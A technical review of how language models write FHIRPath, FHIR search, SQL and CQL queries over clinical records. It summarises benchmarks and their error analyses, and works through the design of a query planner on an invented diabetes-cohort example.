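Lee and colleagues expect faster hardware and better FHIR interfaces to make multi-patient questions practical. Knorr and colleagues write that their retrieval method won't scale efficiently to large populations without a planning layer for targeted FHIR searches, and they propose training a model to plan those searches.

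## Models that write the query

An agent can answer a question about a record without reading it. The model can write a formal query, and another program can run it on the data and return only the result. A long record then takes up no more of the context window than a short one. But a model that never sees the data can't detect when a hospital uses a local code or an unexpected field.

### Reading a FHIRPath expression

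FHIRPath, the language that ViewDefinitions use for their columns, can also express a whole question. This expression finds patient B's latest HbA1c in a Bundle that contains B's whole record:

```
Bundle.entry.resource
  .where(resourceType = 'Observation')
  .where(code.coding.where(code = '4548-4').exists())
  .sort(effectiveDateTime)
  .last()
  .valueQuantity.value
```

Each part works on the output of the part before it:

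| Part | What it leaves |
|---|---|
| `Bundle.entry.resource` | Every resource in B's record |
| First `where` | B's Observations |
| Second `where` | B's two HbA1c results |
| `sort` | The same two results, oldest first |
| `last` | The result from August |
| `valueQuantity.value` | 9.6 |

The second `where` searches the list of codings because one result can have several. A shorter test, `code.coding.code = '4548-4'`, would miss a result that has both a LOINC code and a local one, because FHIRPath compares the whole list with a single value. A more careful query would also check the result's status and unit.

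### FHIRPath-QA

Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) tested whether models can write such expressions in *FHIRPath-QA*. They took 61 question templates about single patients from EHRSQL, an earlier set of hospital questions, and wrote a correct FHIRPath query for each. GPT-4o then reworded the questions as a clinician or a patient might ask them. Filling in the templates with details from the 100 patients in the MIMIC-IV demo produced over 14,000 question-query pairs. Of these, 2,095 also have checked answers, and the rest serve as training data.

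The team compared two agents, each with a single attempt. The retrieval agent chose which resources to fetch and read them as JSON. The query-writing agent wrote a FHIRPath expression, which a program ran on the patient's complete Bundle.

With o4-mini, retrieval used about 630,000 tokens per question, while query writing used about 1,600. The retrieval figure includes text the agent tried to send that exceeded the model's limit.

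The accuracy results are less one-sided. These are the scores for questions in clinician wording:

| Model | Retrieval | Query writing | Retrieval, without failures | Query writing, without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33% | 35% | 51% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 25% | 45% | 26% |

Retrieval failed when the record didn't fit in the context window, and query writing failed when the expression wasn't valid FHIRPath. On questions where neither agent failed, retrieval was clearly more accurate. But o4-mini's retrieval agent failed on 36% of questions, compared with 9% for query writing, so it lost that advantage when failures were counted as wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini has a much longer context window, and its retrieval agent was still much more accurate with failures counted this way.

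Leaving out failures makes retrieval look better than it was, because it removes the patients with the longest records. Counting the failures makes the result depend on the context windows of these particular models. The fairest reading is that untrained models were poor at both tasks, and that writing queries took far less compute.

The retrieval agent was also a fairly weak baseline. It read raw JSON in one pass and couldn't run code, unlike the best agent that Lee and colleagues tested. Frew and colleagues didn't test an agent like that one, which also keeps most of the data out of the context window.

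### Fine-tuning and date errors

Frew and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, training them further on example questions paired with correct queries. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 27% to 79% on new wordings of its training questions. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the test set, 73% for clinician wording and 66% for patient wording, probably because that set includes question types left out of training.

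Training on data from 10 patients raised GPT-4o mini's score on clinician wording from 25% to 70%, and using all 100 patients added only three more points.

Fine-tuning also helped with four new question types that used resource types from the training data. It lowered accuracy on five others that needed Location or MedicationAdministration, which the training data didn't include. A hospital that trains a model on its most common resource types could therefore make it worse at querying the rest.

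In some fine-tuned models, up to 30% of the wrong answers came from queries that were correct except for the date filter. For example, one question asked when a patient had last been prescribed an intravenous drug "until last year", with the current date set to 2 September 2137. The model set the cutoff at the end of 2137 instead of 2136, so the query returned an order from that same day.

Some of these errors are debatable. For a question about events "since 10 years ago", with the date set to 12 March 2116, the benchmark's query starts on 1 January 2106. The model's query starts on 12 March 2106, which is how I would read the question. Ordinary code can calculate dates reliably once someone has chosen the rule, so a model doesn't need to.

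Other mistakes are harder to fix with code. When asked how many medications a patient had been issued, one model counted 1,442 orders instead of 258 different drugs. Another question, worded as a patient would ask it, was how many times "I took" potassium chloride. The model searched MedicationRequest rather than MedicationAdministration and got zero instead of one. Both expressions were valid, so neither produced an error.

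### Where the expression runs

FHIRPath-QA's method saves model tokens but not data transfer. Each expression ran over the patient's complete Bundle, the output of `$everything`. To answer the diabetes manager's question this way, a program would first have to fetch 20,000 complete records. The method still helps protect privacy, because the records can stay on the hospital's computers even if an outside company runs the model.

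The download would be much smaller if the FHIR server ran the expression and returned only the value. But R4 search has no standard parameter that accepts an arbitrary FHIRPath expression and returns its value. Many servers do evaluate FHIRPath internally when they build their indexes, because R4 uses it to define search parameters. I think Frew and colleagues overstate what an agent can count on when they describe FHIRPath as broadly supported at the API layer, in contrast to SQL, which needs direct database access.

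Programs that do run FHIRPath also differ in which features they support. The benchmark's queries use `sort`, which isn't in the language's first normative release, so a program that implements only that release would reject them.

For now, the dependable approach is to fetch data with a FHIR search and then run FHIRPath on the result. If the search requests only patient B's HbA1c results, the FHIRPath expression processes two resources instead of the whole record.

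### Writing FHIR searches

A FHIR search runs on the server, so a well-written one reduces both data transfer and the number of tokens the model uses. Some benchmarks already require models to write these searches. *MedAgentBench* (2025) instructs the model to write each GET request in full, including the address and every parameter.

Ilya Beda's search tool for Beda EMR combines the two languages, according to Health Samurai. In a March 2026 demonstration, the model wrote a FHIR search to select the records and a list of FHIRPath expressions to fill the columns of a results table. A request for the oldest male patient with a stroke became a condition filter and a sort by birth date. The search might look like this:

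```
GET /Patient?gender=male
  &_has:Condition:patient:code=[stroke code]
  &_sort=birthdate&_count=1
```

The tool checks what the model writes before using it. It sends the search to the server with `_count=0`, which returns no records, and accepts the search if there is no error. Beda called this check lazy. It would miss a misspelt condition filter on a lenient server, though not with strict handling. For FHIRPath, a separate validation engine rejects fields that don't exist, such as `patient.firstName`.

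Neither check can detect a poor choice of medical term. A search for "twisted ankle" returned an empty list because the SNOMED CT term is "sprained ankle". Beda addresses this by looking up synonyms in SNOMED CT and keeping only the candidates in the intended value set.

That doesn't cover data coded in other systems, as vaccines often are. One proposal is to have the tool read the hospital's profiles to find the right value set, and another is to give the model statistics about the codes in the data. The second seems more reliable to me, since records don't always follow their profiles. Health Samurai's notes don't include accuracy figures for the tool.

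### SQL for many patients

Most research on population questions uses SQL. In a text-to-SQL system, the model receives a question and a description of the database tables, then writes the query.

*M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) connected models to the MIMIC-IV tables through MCP. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% on 100 answerable questions from EHRSQL-2024, and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 93% while running on a laptop. One sample query was for the three drugs most often prescribed after a diagnosis of anaemia in patients aged 60 or over.

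FHIR-AgentBench takes its questions from the same collection, and its best agent answered only half of them correctly. The comparison with M3 is loose, because the models differ and M3 used the tidied copy of the hospital's records, but the large gap still suggests that clean tables are much easier to query than linked FHIR resources.

M3's test database had only 100 patients. The smaller model was less good at recognising questions that the database couldn't answer, correctly declining 69 out of 100.

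*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets 633 harder questions on the full MIMIC-IV database, which covers more than 360,000 people. Each question concerns a group of similar patients. One question is how many heart attack patients comparable to an 81-year-old woman returned to hospital within 30 days. Comparable patients are women aged 76 to 86 with Medicare insurance who had been transferred from another hospital.

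Of the 22 models tested, GPT-5-mini had the highest average score for its query results, at 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on easy questions and 67.2% on hard ones. These scores may be too high, because the grading accepts any output with the right columns and clinically plausible values. When the judge examined the SQL itself, GPT-5-mini scored only 42.7%, although strict marking can also penalise valid SQL that takes a different approach.

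*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans, one finds medical codes and one writes SQL for OMOP databases. The system returned the correct result for 87% of 266 questions on live hospital data from Lancashire Teaching Hospitals in England, held in a database covering over two million patients. It scored 84% on MIMIC-IV.

Accuracy fell to 40% for questions with three or more medical concepts. Moeller-Grell and colleagues attribute this to extra code lookups and corrections, which overflowed the context window available on their hardware. The manager's question would fall in this group because it involves type 2 diabetes, HbA1c and insulin. It also concerns patients without an insulin order, whereas the test's main question types cover conditions and drugs that patients do have.

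In the Lancashire data, the system got 94% of questions about a single condition right, but only 50% of those about a single drug.

### Queries that select the wrong patients

A query can run without errors and still select the wrong people. Shen and colleagues reviewed 60 of GPT-5-mini's answers and attributed 54% of the errors to how the model defined the patient group. Typically, the model replaced exact diagnosis codes with a keyword search, which let in patients who didn't belong. When the team supplied checked diagnosis codes and the expected output columns, the score rose from 70% to 77% on hard questions and from 76% to 86% on medium ones. The test doesn't separate the two hints, so the codes may account for only part of the gain.

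The patients found by a model's query can differ greatly from those found using expert-approved code lists. In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn the entry criteria of clinical trials into SQL. They ran the queries on the records of 4.95 million patients at a hospital in Seoul and compared the results with those from expert-approved code lists. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. It was 0.81 for type 1 diabetes, 0.03 for type 2 and zero for pregnancy.

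One of the two type 2 groups was entirely contained in the other and was about 3% of its size. The model rarely followed code hierarchies, so it probably searched for a general code and missed the narrower ones beneath it. An error on that scale would cut the manager's 20,000 patients to about 600. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2024, and newer models should do better, but SQL with this kind of error would still look correct.

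More recent models also made mistakes with type 2 diabetes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 write SQL queries from published rules for identifying patients with five conditions. All 30 queries ran after minor fixes. For type 2 diabetes, though, o3 merged several sets of requirements into a broad OR condition and dropped the rules on timing and number of visits. Claude Opus 4.1 got some of the laboratory cutoffs wrong.

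Yan and colleagues blame the documentation more than the models for errors in the queries. Queries were best for autoimmune disease, where the source document sets out its logic almost as code, and worst when the models had only a diagram. But poor documentation can't explain every error, because even with the full autoimmune document, Claude Opus 4.1 added diseases that weren't in it and left out many that were.

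Ambiguous column names cause similar errors on a smaller scale. *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application* (Far, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 30 questions about one table of 2,420 patients. GPT-4o got 63% right when it was given descriptions of every column, and 53% when a similarity search chose the columns. Asked about patients on the transplant list, the version with the search used a liver score from the time of the transplant instead of the earlier score. With only 30 questions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

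### Clinical Quality Language

There is much less evidence on models that write CQL. *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (2024) found that generated CQL lacked code definitions and the line that sets the context, and cited a SNOMED CT code that doesn't exist. The paper suggests that models had seen too few examples of the language. Current models may have improved, but SQL will remain far more common in their training data.

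In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026), a person, rather than a model, writes the CQL, and the engine sends a language model a yes-or-no question whenever a rule depends on free text. Two models running on local computers scored 72% and 93% in a feasibility test. This method could find insulin mentioned only in a clinic letter, but checking all 20,000 of the manager's patients would take many model calls, so it makes more sense after ordinary filters have shortened the list.

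### Leaving the SQL to ordinary code

In some newer systems, the model describes the patients it needs and a conventional program writes the SQL. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the NHS in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, where 128 staff have used it at practices covering 148,319 patients. The local NHS body had already defined 16,452 medical concepts, each with its own set of codes. The model combines these concepts into a statement such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", which the host system converts to SQL and runs. The model never receives patient data, and a doctor can check the logic without knowing SQL.

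In a test with 82 questions from real users, the lists contained an average of 74% of the right patients per question, and an average of 71% of the patients listed belonged there. Results for individual questions could be much better or worse.

A single agent that did everything performed poorly in long conversations. A search for "diabetes" alone returns 407 concepts, and such results accumulate in the context window. The agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.12 when all the questions were asked in one chat and 0.66 when they were asked separately. Giving the concept search to a second agent with a fresh context window raised the score for the long chat to 0.73. A medical dictionary helped little on these questions, but on a separate test with drug brand names it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.85.

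The design depends on someone having defined the right concepts. If nobody has defined one for "no active insulin order", the model can build it only from existing concepts. A doctor who approves "Diabetes 2" also has to trust the codes behind it.

In *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records* (2025), the model still writes SQL, but it uses placeholders for the medical codes, which the system fills in afterwards. The system also runs a separate query for each criterion and shows how many patients remain at each step. If the insulin criterion removed nobody from the manager's list, the mistake would be easy to spot.

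*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to requests that users revise. A language model, Qwen3-8B, writes a structured list of requirements, and ordinary software finds the hospital's codes and builds the SQL. If a user changes the HbA1c threshold from 9% to 8%, the model rewrites only that requirement, and the system reuses any results that the change doesn't affect.

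In a test with 100 requests based on clinical trials and 126 follow-up corrections, this cut the average time for a correction by 65% once the first answer was complete. The F1 score for the requirements was 77.0%, close to the 76.4% from rewriting the whole list each time. The scoring didn't accept synonyms, so some of the apparent errors may be harmless. In a separate test, 13 hand-written patient definitions all ran successfully on MIMIC-IV, but the team didn't check whether they selected the right patients.

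## What a query-planning layer has to do

A query planner turns a question into an ordered set of data requests, choosing the route that takes the least work and still gives the right answer. SQL databases have had one for decades. When a query joins three tables, the database decides which to read first and which indexes to use. A FHIR server can do something similar within one search, but it doesn't coordinate separate searches, so the agent or the software around it has to.

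In outline, the work looks like this:

```
definition = settle_meaning(question)      # ask the user if unclear
features   = read_capabilities(server)

for each criterion in definition:
    codes  = find_codes(criterion, site)
    sample = fetch_a_few_records(codes)
    search = build_search(codes, sample, features)
    size   = count_matches(search)

route = cheapest_correct_route(definition, sizes, limits)

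for each search, in the best order:
    rows = run(search, needed_fields, limits)
    if rows look wrong: revise the plan

patients = join_by_patient(rows)           # find latest, then compare
return number of patients, definition, size of each step
```

### Fixing the meaning

The diabetes manager wants to know how many adults with type 2 diabetes have a latest HbA1c over 9% and no active insulin order. Before any search, the planner has to settle several points that the question leaves open:

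| Phrase | What is unclear | Choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Age on which date | 18 or over today |
| Type 2 diabetes | Diagnosis, drug or either | A diagnosis code |
| Latest HbA1c | Which date, and how far back | Date of the blood draw, past 12 months |
| Over 9% | Whether exactly 9% counts | Above 9% only |
| No active insulin order | Which products | Any product containing insulin |

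The 12-month limit saves a lot of fetching, but it changes the question. A patient whose last test was two years ago now counts as untested, so the manager needs to see the limit next to the answer.

Models don't reliably request clarification about such choices. Chen and colleagues included eight deliberately ambiguous corrections in their CohortFlow tests. Their system requested clarification in one case, and a version that rewrote the whole list of requirements each time did so in four. Neither result is good, though the model was small and compressed, and eight cases are too few to rank the two designs.

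Ordinary code can help by treating the definition as a form with required fields. If the time limit is blank, the program stops and prompts for one. This works only for choices that the form's designer anticipated.

### Finding the codes

Each criterion then needs a list of codes that the hospital uses. CohortFlow first looks for an exact match in the hospital's dictionary. If there is none, it ranks entries by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. A medical language model suggests other names only if that search fails, and the program looks those names up in the same dictionary. The model can't invent a code this way, but it can still lead the program to a wrong one.

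Abbreviations are a common cause of wrong matches. Boyle and colleagues report that a pharmacist using ClinQueryAgent, the NHS system in Nottingham, asked how many patients were prescribed PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy). The agent instead counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug. The pharmacist could have caught the error if the agent had shown the full name of the drug it chose before running the query.

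Code lists can also get long. The Nottingham definition of type 2 diabetes has more than 160 codes, and long lists slow some servers down. Blaze counted diagnoses for 1,000 patients in 1.4 to 3 seconds with a list of 1,000 codes, depending on the machine. With 10,000 codes, the count took 21 to 43 seconds, even though only about 1,000 records matched. A planner can shorten the list by removing codes that never occur at the hospital.

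The query-planning layer needs an inventory of the codes in use, which FHIR search can't produce directly. A nightly job on an analytic copy of the data could produce one. The German research data portal now offers something close to this, with new volume estimates that show users in advance which structured data are available (Overton, 2026, *Aktueller Stand des FDPG*). Overton considers the estimates especially useful because one item can correspond to so many LOINC codes.

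### Checking the server and the records

The server's CapabilityStatement lists the searches it accepts, but some limits appear only in its documentation. Blaze's *Search Type* gives several that would affect a plan:

- Blaze can sort results only by identifier or by when a record last changed. A request for the newest blood test with `_sort=-date` won't work, so a program has to fetch the results and find the latest itself.
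- A page holds 50 resources by default and 10,000 at most.
- If a date has no time zone, Blaze uses UTC. A search for 2024 therefore misses a German result from midnight on 1 January, because it was still 2023 in UTC.
- Blaze has a faster method for searches by code and patient, but uses it only if the request gives the code system as well as the code and makes clear that the reference is to a patient.

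A programmer can build these rules into request templates once. A model that writes every request from scratch has to remember them each time.

The planner also has to check how the hospital records each fact. Knorr and colleagues argue that a plan written in one go is brittle because it assumes a fixed layout. Their agent can first print sample records and then adjust its approach, a process they call schema discovery. For the manager's question, a few insulin orders would show whether the drug's code is in the order itself or in a separate Medication resource. A few HbA1c results would show which codes and units the hospital uses.

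The first 20 records a server returns may all come from the same year or laboratory. Sampling a few from each of several years and departments is safer, because a hospital that changed laboratory systems in 2022, for example, may have different codes before and after the change.

### Estimating sizes with counts

With `_summary=count`, the planner can compare options before fetching anything. On a data set with a million artificial patients, Blaze counted 27.3 million results for one code in 5 to 8 seconds, while downloading them took about seven minutes.

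Some counts are much slower:

| What Blaze counted | Matches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One code | 10.1 million | 2.4 seconds |
| The same code, 2013 only | 549,000 | 45 seconds |
| Five common laboratory codes, with filters for status and category | 90.3 million | 2.6 to 6.7 minutes |

The first two rows come from the same machine. Adding the date filter cut the number of matches to a twentieth but made the count 19 times slower. A planner should therefore give each count a time limit and, if it runs out, fall back on a simpler count, such as the count for the code alone, which still gives an upper bound.

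Counts can also show that a server ignored a filter. If a hospital's server returns a count of 150,000 HbA1c results both with and without a date filter, it probably didn't apply the filter.

Some servers give more detail. Health Samurai's *Index management* documents an `_explain` option that returns the SQL behind a FHIR search, along with the database's query plan and cost estimates. The option would be very useful to a planner, but it isn't part of the FHIR standard.

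### The diabetes question, worked through

Take an invented hospital with 100,000 patients and 60 million Observations. It is smaller than the one in the earlier cost estimates, and all the figures in this example are made up. Samples show that the hospital reports HbA1c in percent and puts drug codes directly in its orders, so three searches are enough:

```
GET /Condition?code=[type 2 diabetes codes]
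  &patient.birthdate=le2008-12-05

GET /Observation?code=[HbA1c codes]
  &date=ge2025-12-05

GET /MedicationRequest?code=[insulin codes]
  &status=active
```

The planner first sends each search as a count:

| Search | Matches | Pages of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes diagnoses in adults | 8,000 | 8 |
| HbA1c results in the past year | 20,000 | 20 |
| Active insulin orders | 3,000 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31,000** | **31** |
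| All Observations, for comparison | 60 million | 60,000 |

At a tenth of a second per page, the three searches take about three seconds. Fetching every Observation takes an hour and 40 minutes.

The 31,000 resources would still come to about 10 million model tokens, so a program reads them and the model doesn't. The program removes invalid records, such as refuted diagnoses and results entered in error. It then groups what is left by patient:

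```
diabetes = patients with a type 2 diabetes diagnosis
high     = patients whose latest HbA1c is over 9%
insulin  = patients with an active insulin order

answer   = patients in diabetes and high, minus insulin
```

| Step | Patients left |
|---|---|
| Adults with type 2 diabetes | 6,500 |
| Has an HbA1c result from the past year | 5,300 |
| Latest result is over 9% | 900 |
| No active insulin order | 520 |

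There are fewer patients than diagnoses because some patients have the same diagnosis recorded more than once. The answer is 520. The planner should also report the 1,200 adults with diabetes who had no test in the past year, because the manager may want to contact them.

### A cheaper plan with the wrong answer

A planner that only minimises pages would add the filter for values over 9% to the HbA1c search. If 1,900 results in the past year were that high, the search would need two pages instead of 20, and the whole plan 13 instead of 31.

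But this finds everyone who had a high result at any time in the year. In the example, 1,300 adults with diabetes did, and 400 of them have since improved to 9% or below. After removing the 500 who are on insulin, the program reports 800 patients instead of 520. The 280 extra patients all have a latest result of 9% or below, like patient A in the four-patient example.

The filter can still be used to find candidates. Everyone who belongs in the count must be among the 800, so the program can fetch all of the past year's HbA1c results for those 800 people and check which is newest. If they have 1,700 results between them, that takes two more pages:

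| Plan | Pages | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch all Observations, filter afterwards | About 60,000 | 520 |
| Three targeted searches | 31 | 520 |
| Keep only results over 9%, then find the latest | 13 | 800 (wrong) |
| Use results over 9% to find candidates, then fetch all their results | 15 | 520 |

The 15-page plan works only if the numeric filter finds every high result. It would miss a patient if the laboratory stored their only high result as the text "9.6 %", while a program that fetches all the HbA1c results could detect the text. Saving 16 pages isn't worth that risk, but the larger saving with a hundred times as many patients might be.

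A planner also has to distinguish steps it can reorder from steps it can't. It can look up diagnoses before or after insulin orders, because either order gives the same final set of patients. But it must select the latest result before applying the threshold. That rule is easy to write into a program, but a model could easily break it when a shortcut looks efficient.

### Ordering the searches

The three searches don't depend on one another, so the program can run them at the same time. Alternatively, it can find the patients with diabetes first and then request HbA1c results only for them, in batches of up to 1,000 patients. If those patients have 12,000 of the 20,000 results, seven batches would need about 13 pages instead of 20.

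This saves little time, but it keeps 8,000 results for people without a diabetes diagnosis on the server, which helps satisfy the minimum necessary rule. It saves much more time when the disease is rare. If only 200 patients had the diagnosis, one batch could replace most of the 20 pages.

Restricting a search to known patients can also avoid a slow date filter. Blaze took 378 seconds to download one code's results from 2020 across a million patients, but 0.13 seconds when the search covered only 1,000 patients. The smaller search returned far fewer results, but a planner that already has its list of patients doesn't need results for anyone else.

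The program should request only the fields it will use:

| Resource | Fields |
|---|---|
| Condition | Patient, clinical status, verification status |
| Observation | Patient, status, date, value with its unit |
| MedicationRequest | Patient, status, intent, drug, `doNotPerform` |

The gain depends on how much of each resource the program can leave out. On one machine, Blaze returned 773,000 full Patient resources in 21 seconds and only their identifiers in under six seconds.

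### Choosing a route

The counts, the age of any existing copy and the user's permissions determine which route is best:

| Situation | Route |
|---|---|
| One patient, or a short list that needs current data | FHIR search |
| A large population with a few selective filters | Several FHIR searches, joined by a program |
| Grouping or averages over much of the data | SQL on an existing copy |
| Many such questions and no copy yet | Bulk export, then SQL |
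| A published measure on a server that runs CQL | CQL |

Bulk export can take days, so it's rarely fast enough to answer a question while the user waits, but it can collect data for later questions.

The manager's question at the hypothetical hospital doesn't need SQL. If an analytic copy of the data from last night already exists, SQL is simpler and works just as well for a total, but saving three seconds isn't a good enough reason to build one.

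Now suppose the manager asks how many patients had each kind of laboratory test, and what share of the results were abnormal. The question has no filter that would narrow the search to a small set of records. If the hospital has 25 million laboratory results, the planner's count works out to 25,000 pages, which would take about 42 minutes to fetch. A planner with a limit of 500 pages would send a grouped SQL query to the copy instead.

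If there is no copy, the planner has to consider what else people will ask. Gulden and colleagues needed 86 minutes to convert a data set of about this size into tables. Answering three questions at 42 minutes each would take 126 minutes, so converting the data would save time by the third question, not counting the export time. Pathling and Trino also extracted data faster when the team repeated a query without restarting them, which helps when many questions are similar.

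A planner should also switch methods if the server can't handle a search. In the same benchmark, HAPI FHIR timed out on the haemoglobin search, and sending it again would only have added to the load. Splitting it into one search per filter might have worked, and running the query in SQL did work.

### Limits and surprises

Every plan needs limits on pages, time and model tokens. The token limit matters even if the model never reads a patient's record, because lists of codes and earlier results build up in its context window. When Boyle and colleagues asked a series of questions in one chat, their single agent used an average of 855,000 tokens per question. Giving the search for medical concepts to a second agent cut that to 56,000.

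If a plan reaches a limit, the program mustn't present a partial result as the answer. The total will be too low if the search for diagnoses stops early, and too high if the search for insulin orders does, because some patients on insulin will stay in the count. The program can also use the earlier counts to detect an incomplete search, such as one that returned 14,000 results when the count was 20,000.

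Some results should make the planner go back a step:

| Surprise | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No insulin orders in the whole hospital | Wrong drug codes, or no orders marked "active" | Look at sample orders |
| Only 200 adults with type 2 diabetes | A general code without its narrower codes | Expand the code list |
| Nearly every HbA1c result is over 9% | Values in mmol/mol | Check the units |
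| A filter removes nobody | Server ignored it | Check the "self" link |

When a plan changes, the program can keep the parts that still apply. CohortFlow does this by recording which results depend on which requirements. In one test, a user widened the allowed gap between a high potassium result and a procedure from 7 to 14 days. The system kept both lists of events and recalculated only the gap between the events.

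Changing part of a plan can also break the logic that connects the parts. After corrections, CohortFlow combined the requirements correctly in 86% of cases, compared with 94% when the model rewrote the whole plan. With only 35 cases, the gap could be due to chance, but it's a good reason to show users the full logic after each change.

Privacy rules can make surprises harder to notice. ClinQueryAgent keeps patient data from its model by returning nothing to it when a query runs, so the model can't tell when the query found nobody. The user has to open the results to find out. A planner could return rounded counts to the model, which would reveal most of the surprises in the table with only a small loss of privacy.

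### The German feasibility portal

The closest thing to a working planner for FHIR search is a German portal that helps researchers find out whether hospitals have enough suitable patients for a study. Gruendner, Deppenwiese and colleagues (2022), in *The Architecture of a Feasibility Query Portal*, describe its first version, built for COVID-19 research and installed at 33 university hospitals. It doesn't use a language model. Researchers pick criteria from a menu, and the software does the rest:

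1. The portal turns the choices into a "Structured Query", a simple format that lists the inclusion and exclusion criteria.
2. Each hospital's software collects the query, so the hospital doesn't have to open its firewall to requests from outside.
3. A program called FLARE adds the narrower codes for each criterion. If a researcher chooses type 2 diabetes, code E11 in the German version of ICD-10, FLARE also searches for subtypes such as E11.0, type 2 diabetes with coma.
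4. A mapping file gives the resource type and search parameters for each criterion, and FLARE writes a separate FHIR search for each one.
5. FLARE downloads the results, extracts the patient identifiers and combines the sets.
6. The hospital returns the number of patients, rounded to the nearest ten.

*Generation of a Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)-based Ontology* describes the logic of a Structured Query as the inclusion criteria AND NOT the exclusion criteria. FHIR search can't express both in one request, so FLARE finds the patients to exclude and subtracts them from those included. A planner would exclude patients on insulin the same way.

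The hospitals can also run the query as CQL if their servers support it. Gruendner and colleagues considered making CQL the shared format, but it can express far more than the portal needs, and a translator that handled only part of it would have been fragile. The same argument applies to language models, because a program can fully check a short list of criteria in a small format much more easily than it can check free-form code.

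Gruendner and colleagues timed both methods on about 10 million artificial resources:

| Criteria | Resources processed | FLARE, using FHIR search | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 4 | 40,000 | 1.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.4 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| 4 | 400,000 | 10.8 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 4 million | 120 seconds | 29 seconds |

FHIR search was faster than CQL when few resources matched but slower when many did. The manager's 31,000 resources are near the point where the two are equally fast. That point will differ on newer software and larger machines, but a planner could measure it at each hospital and choose the faster method for each question. In the portal, each hospital instead picks one method in its settings and uses it for every question.

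The portal has since grown well beyond COVID-19. One of the systems that carry its queries comes from the DSF project, which reports that 25 sites have installed the system for feasibility queries and that the data cover more than 8 million patients and 40 million diagnoses.

The portal works partly because the hospitals first agreed on the same FHIR profiles and code systems, and each has a data centre that converts its records to match. Gruendner and colleagues warn that other countries would have to pay for that work before a similar portal could function. They also describe no criterion for a patient's latest result, so a search for HbA1c over 9% would presumably count everyone who ever had a result above 9%.

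### Other systems that do part of the work

PhenoMan, another German program, handles the definitions. *Ontological representation, classification and data-driven computing of phenotypes* (Uciteli, Beger and colleagues, 2020) describes how it stores each clinical concept with its codes, thresholds and formulas in one file. For body mass index, the file lists the codes for height and weight and the formula that combines them. PhenoMan uses the file to request the data from a FHIR server, calculate the result and write it back. The researchers compared several of PhenoMan's measures with existing statistical programs, using data from thousands of participants in a Leipzig health study. The approach suits measures that a hospital uses repeatedly, but someone has to write each definition.

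*Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records* applies the same set logic as FLARE to an OMOP database, using SQL queries instead of FHIR searches.

CohortFlow first runs filters that need little computation on structured data, then has a model read clinical notes only for patients whose place in the group still depends on the notes. A FHIR planner could copy this order. At the invented hospital, a search of notes for insulin prescribed elsewhere would then cover 520 patients instead of 100,000.

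### Dividing the work between model and code

Most of the planner's steps have a right answer that a program can calculate. Language models are more useful where the wording is vague or the data is unfamiliar:

| Step | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Suggests a reading and words the questions for the user | Stops if a required choice is missing |
| Codes | Suggests synonyms and judges candidates | Looks up codes and adds narrower ones |
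| Local records | Interprets unfamiliar samples | Fetches samples and reads the server's capabilities |
| Size and route | Little or nothing | Runs counts and applies limits |
| Fetching and joining | Little or nothing | Fills in templates, follows pages, finds latest results |
| Surprises | Suggests causes | Detects unexpected counts |

In this arrangement, the model outputs a short definition that a doctor can read. ClinQueryAgent and CohortFlow already work roughly like this with SQL. For FHIR, the Structured Query could be a good starting point if someone added a way to request each patient's latest result.

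### Learned planning and fixed rules

Knorr and colleagues want to go further and train a model to plan the searches. Their own results support this. Practice on one server raised a small model's score from 20% to 77% and reduced the number of turns it needed to reach an answer, without anyone having to write down the server's quirks. A trained planner might also learn which searches a server handles badly, especially if the reward accounted for time and pages of results as well as accuracy.

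The reward should compare lists of patients rather than totals, because a plan can reach the right total with the wrong patients. With the four diabetic patients, an export from July gave the correct count of one but counted patient A instead of B. Training that rewarded only the total would reinforce that mistake. Comparing lists requires someone to establish the correct list for each training question. Thousands of practice runs would also put a heavy load on a clinical server, so the training should use a copy.

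Fixed rules are easier to check and give the same result every time. *Toward cross‐platform electronic health record‐driven phenotyping using Clinical Quality Language* tested a CQL definition of heart failure on two copies of the same 1,000 artificial patients, one in OMOP format and one in FHIR. Both runs selected the same 94 patients. Because the FHIR copy came from the OMOP one, the test shows that the rule runs consistently, but not how it handles differences in the way hospitals record heart failure.

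Those differences between hospitals are the main weakness of fixed rules. A mapping file written for one laboratory system fails without warning when the hospital replaces that system, and a small hospital may have nobody to maintain the file. A model could read sample records and propose an update, which ordinary code would apply to every query once a person approved it. That seems a better first use of machine learning than having a model choose the route for each question, because the most efficient route is simple to calculate from a few counts, but it is hard to write rules for interpreting unfamiliar codes.

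### What nobody has tested

No published system uses FHIR data to go all the way from a plain-English question about a population to a checked list of patients. The two main test sets, one from Lee and colleagues and one from Frew and colleagues, contain only questions about a single patient.

Several individual steps also lack a published test:

- An agent that uses counts to estimate the cost of different FHIR searches before choosing one.
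- A planner that switches between FHIR search, CQL and SQL depending on the question.
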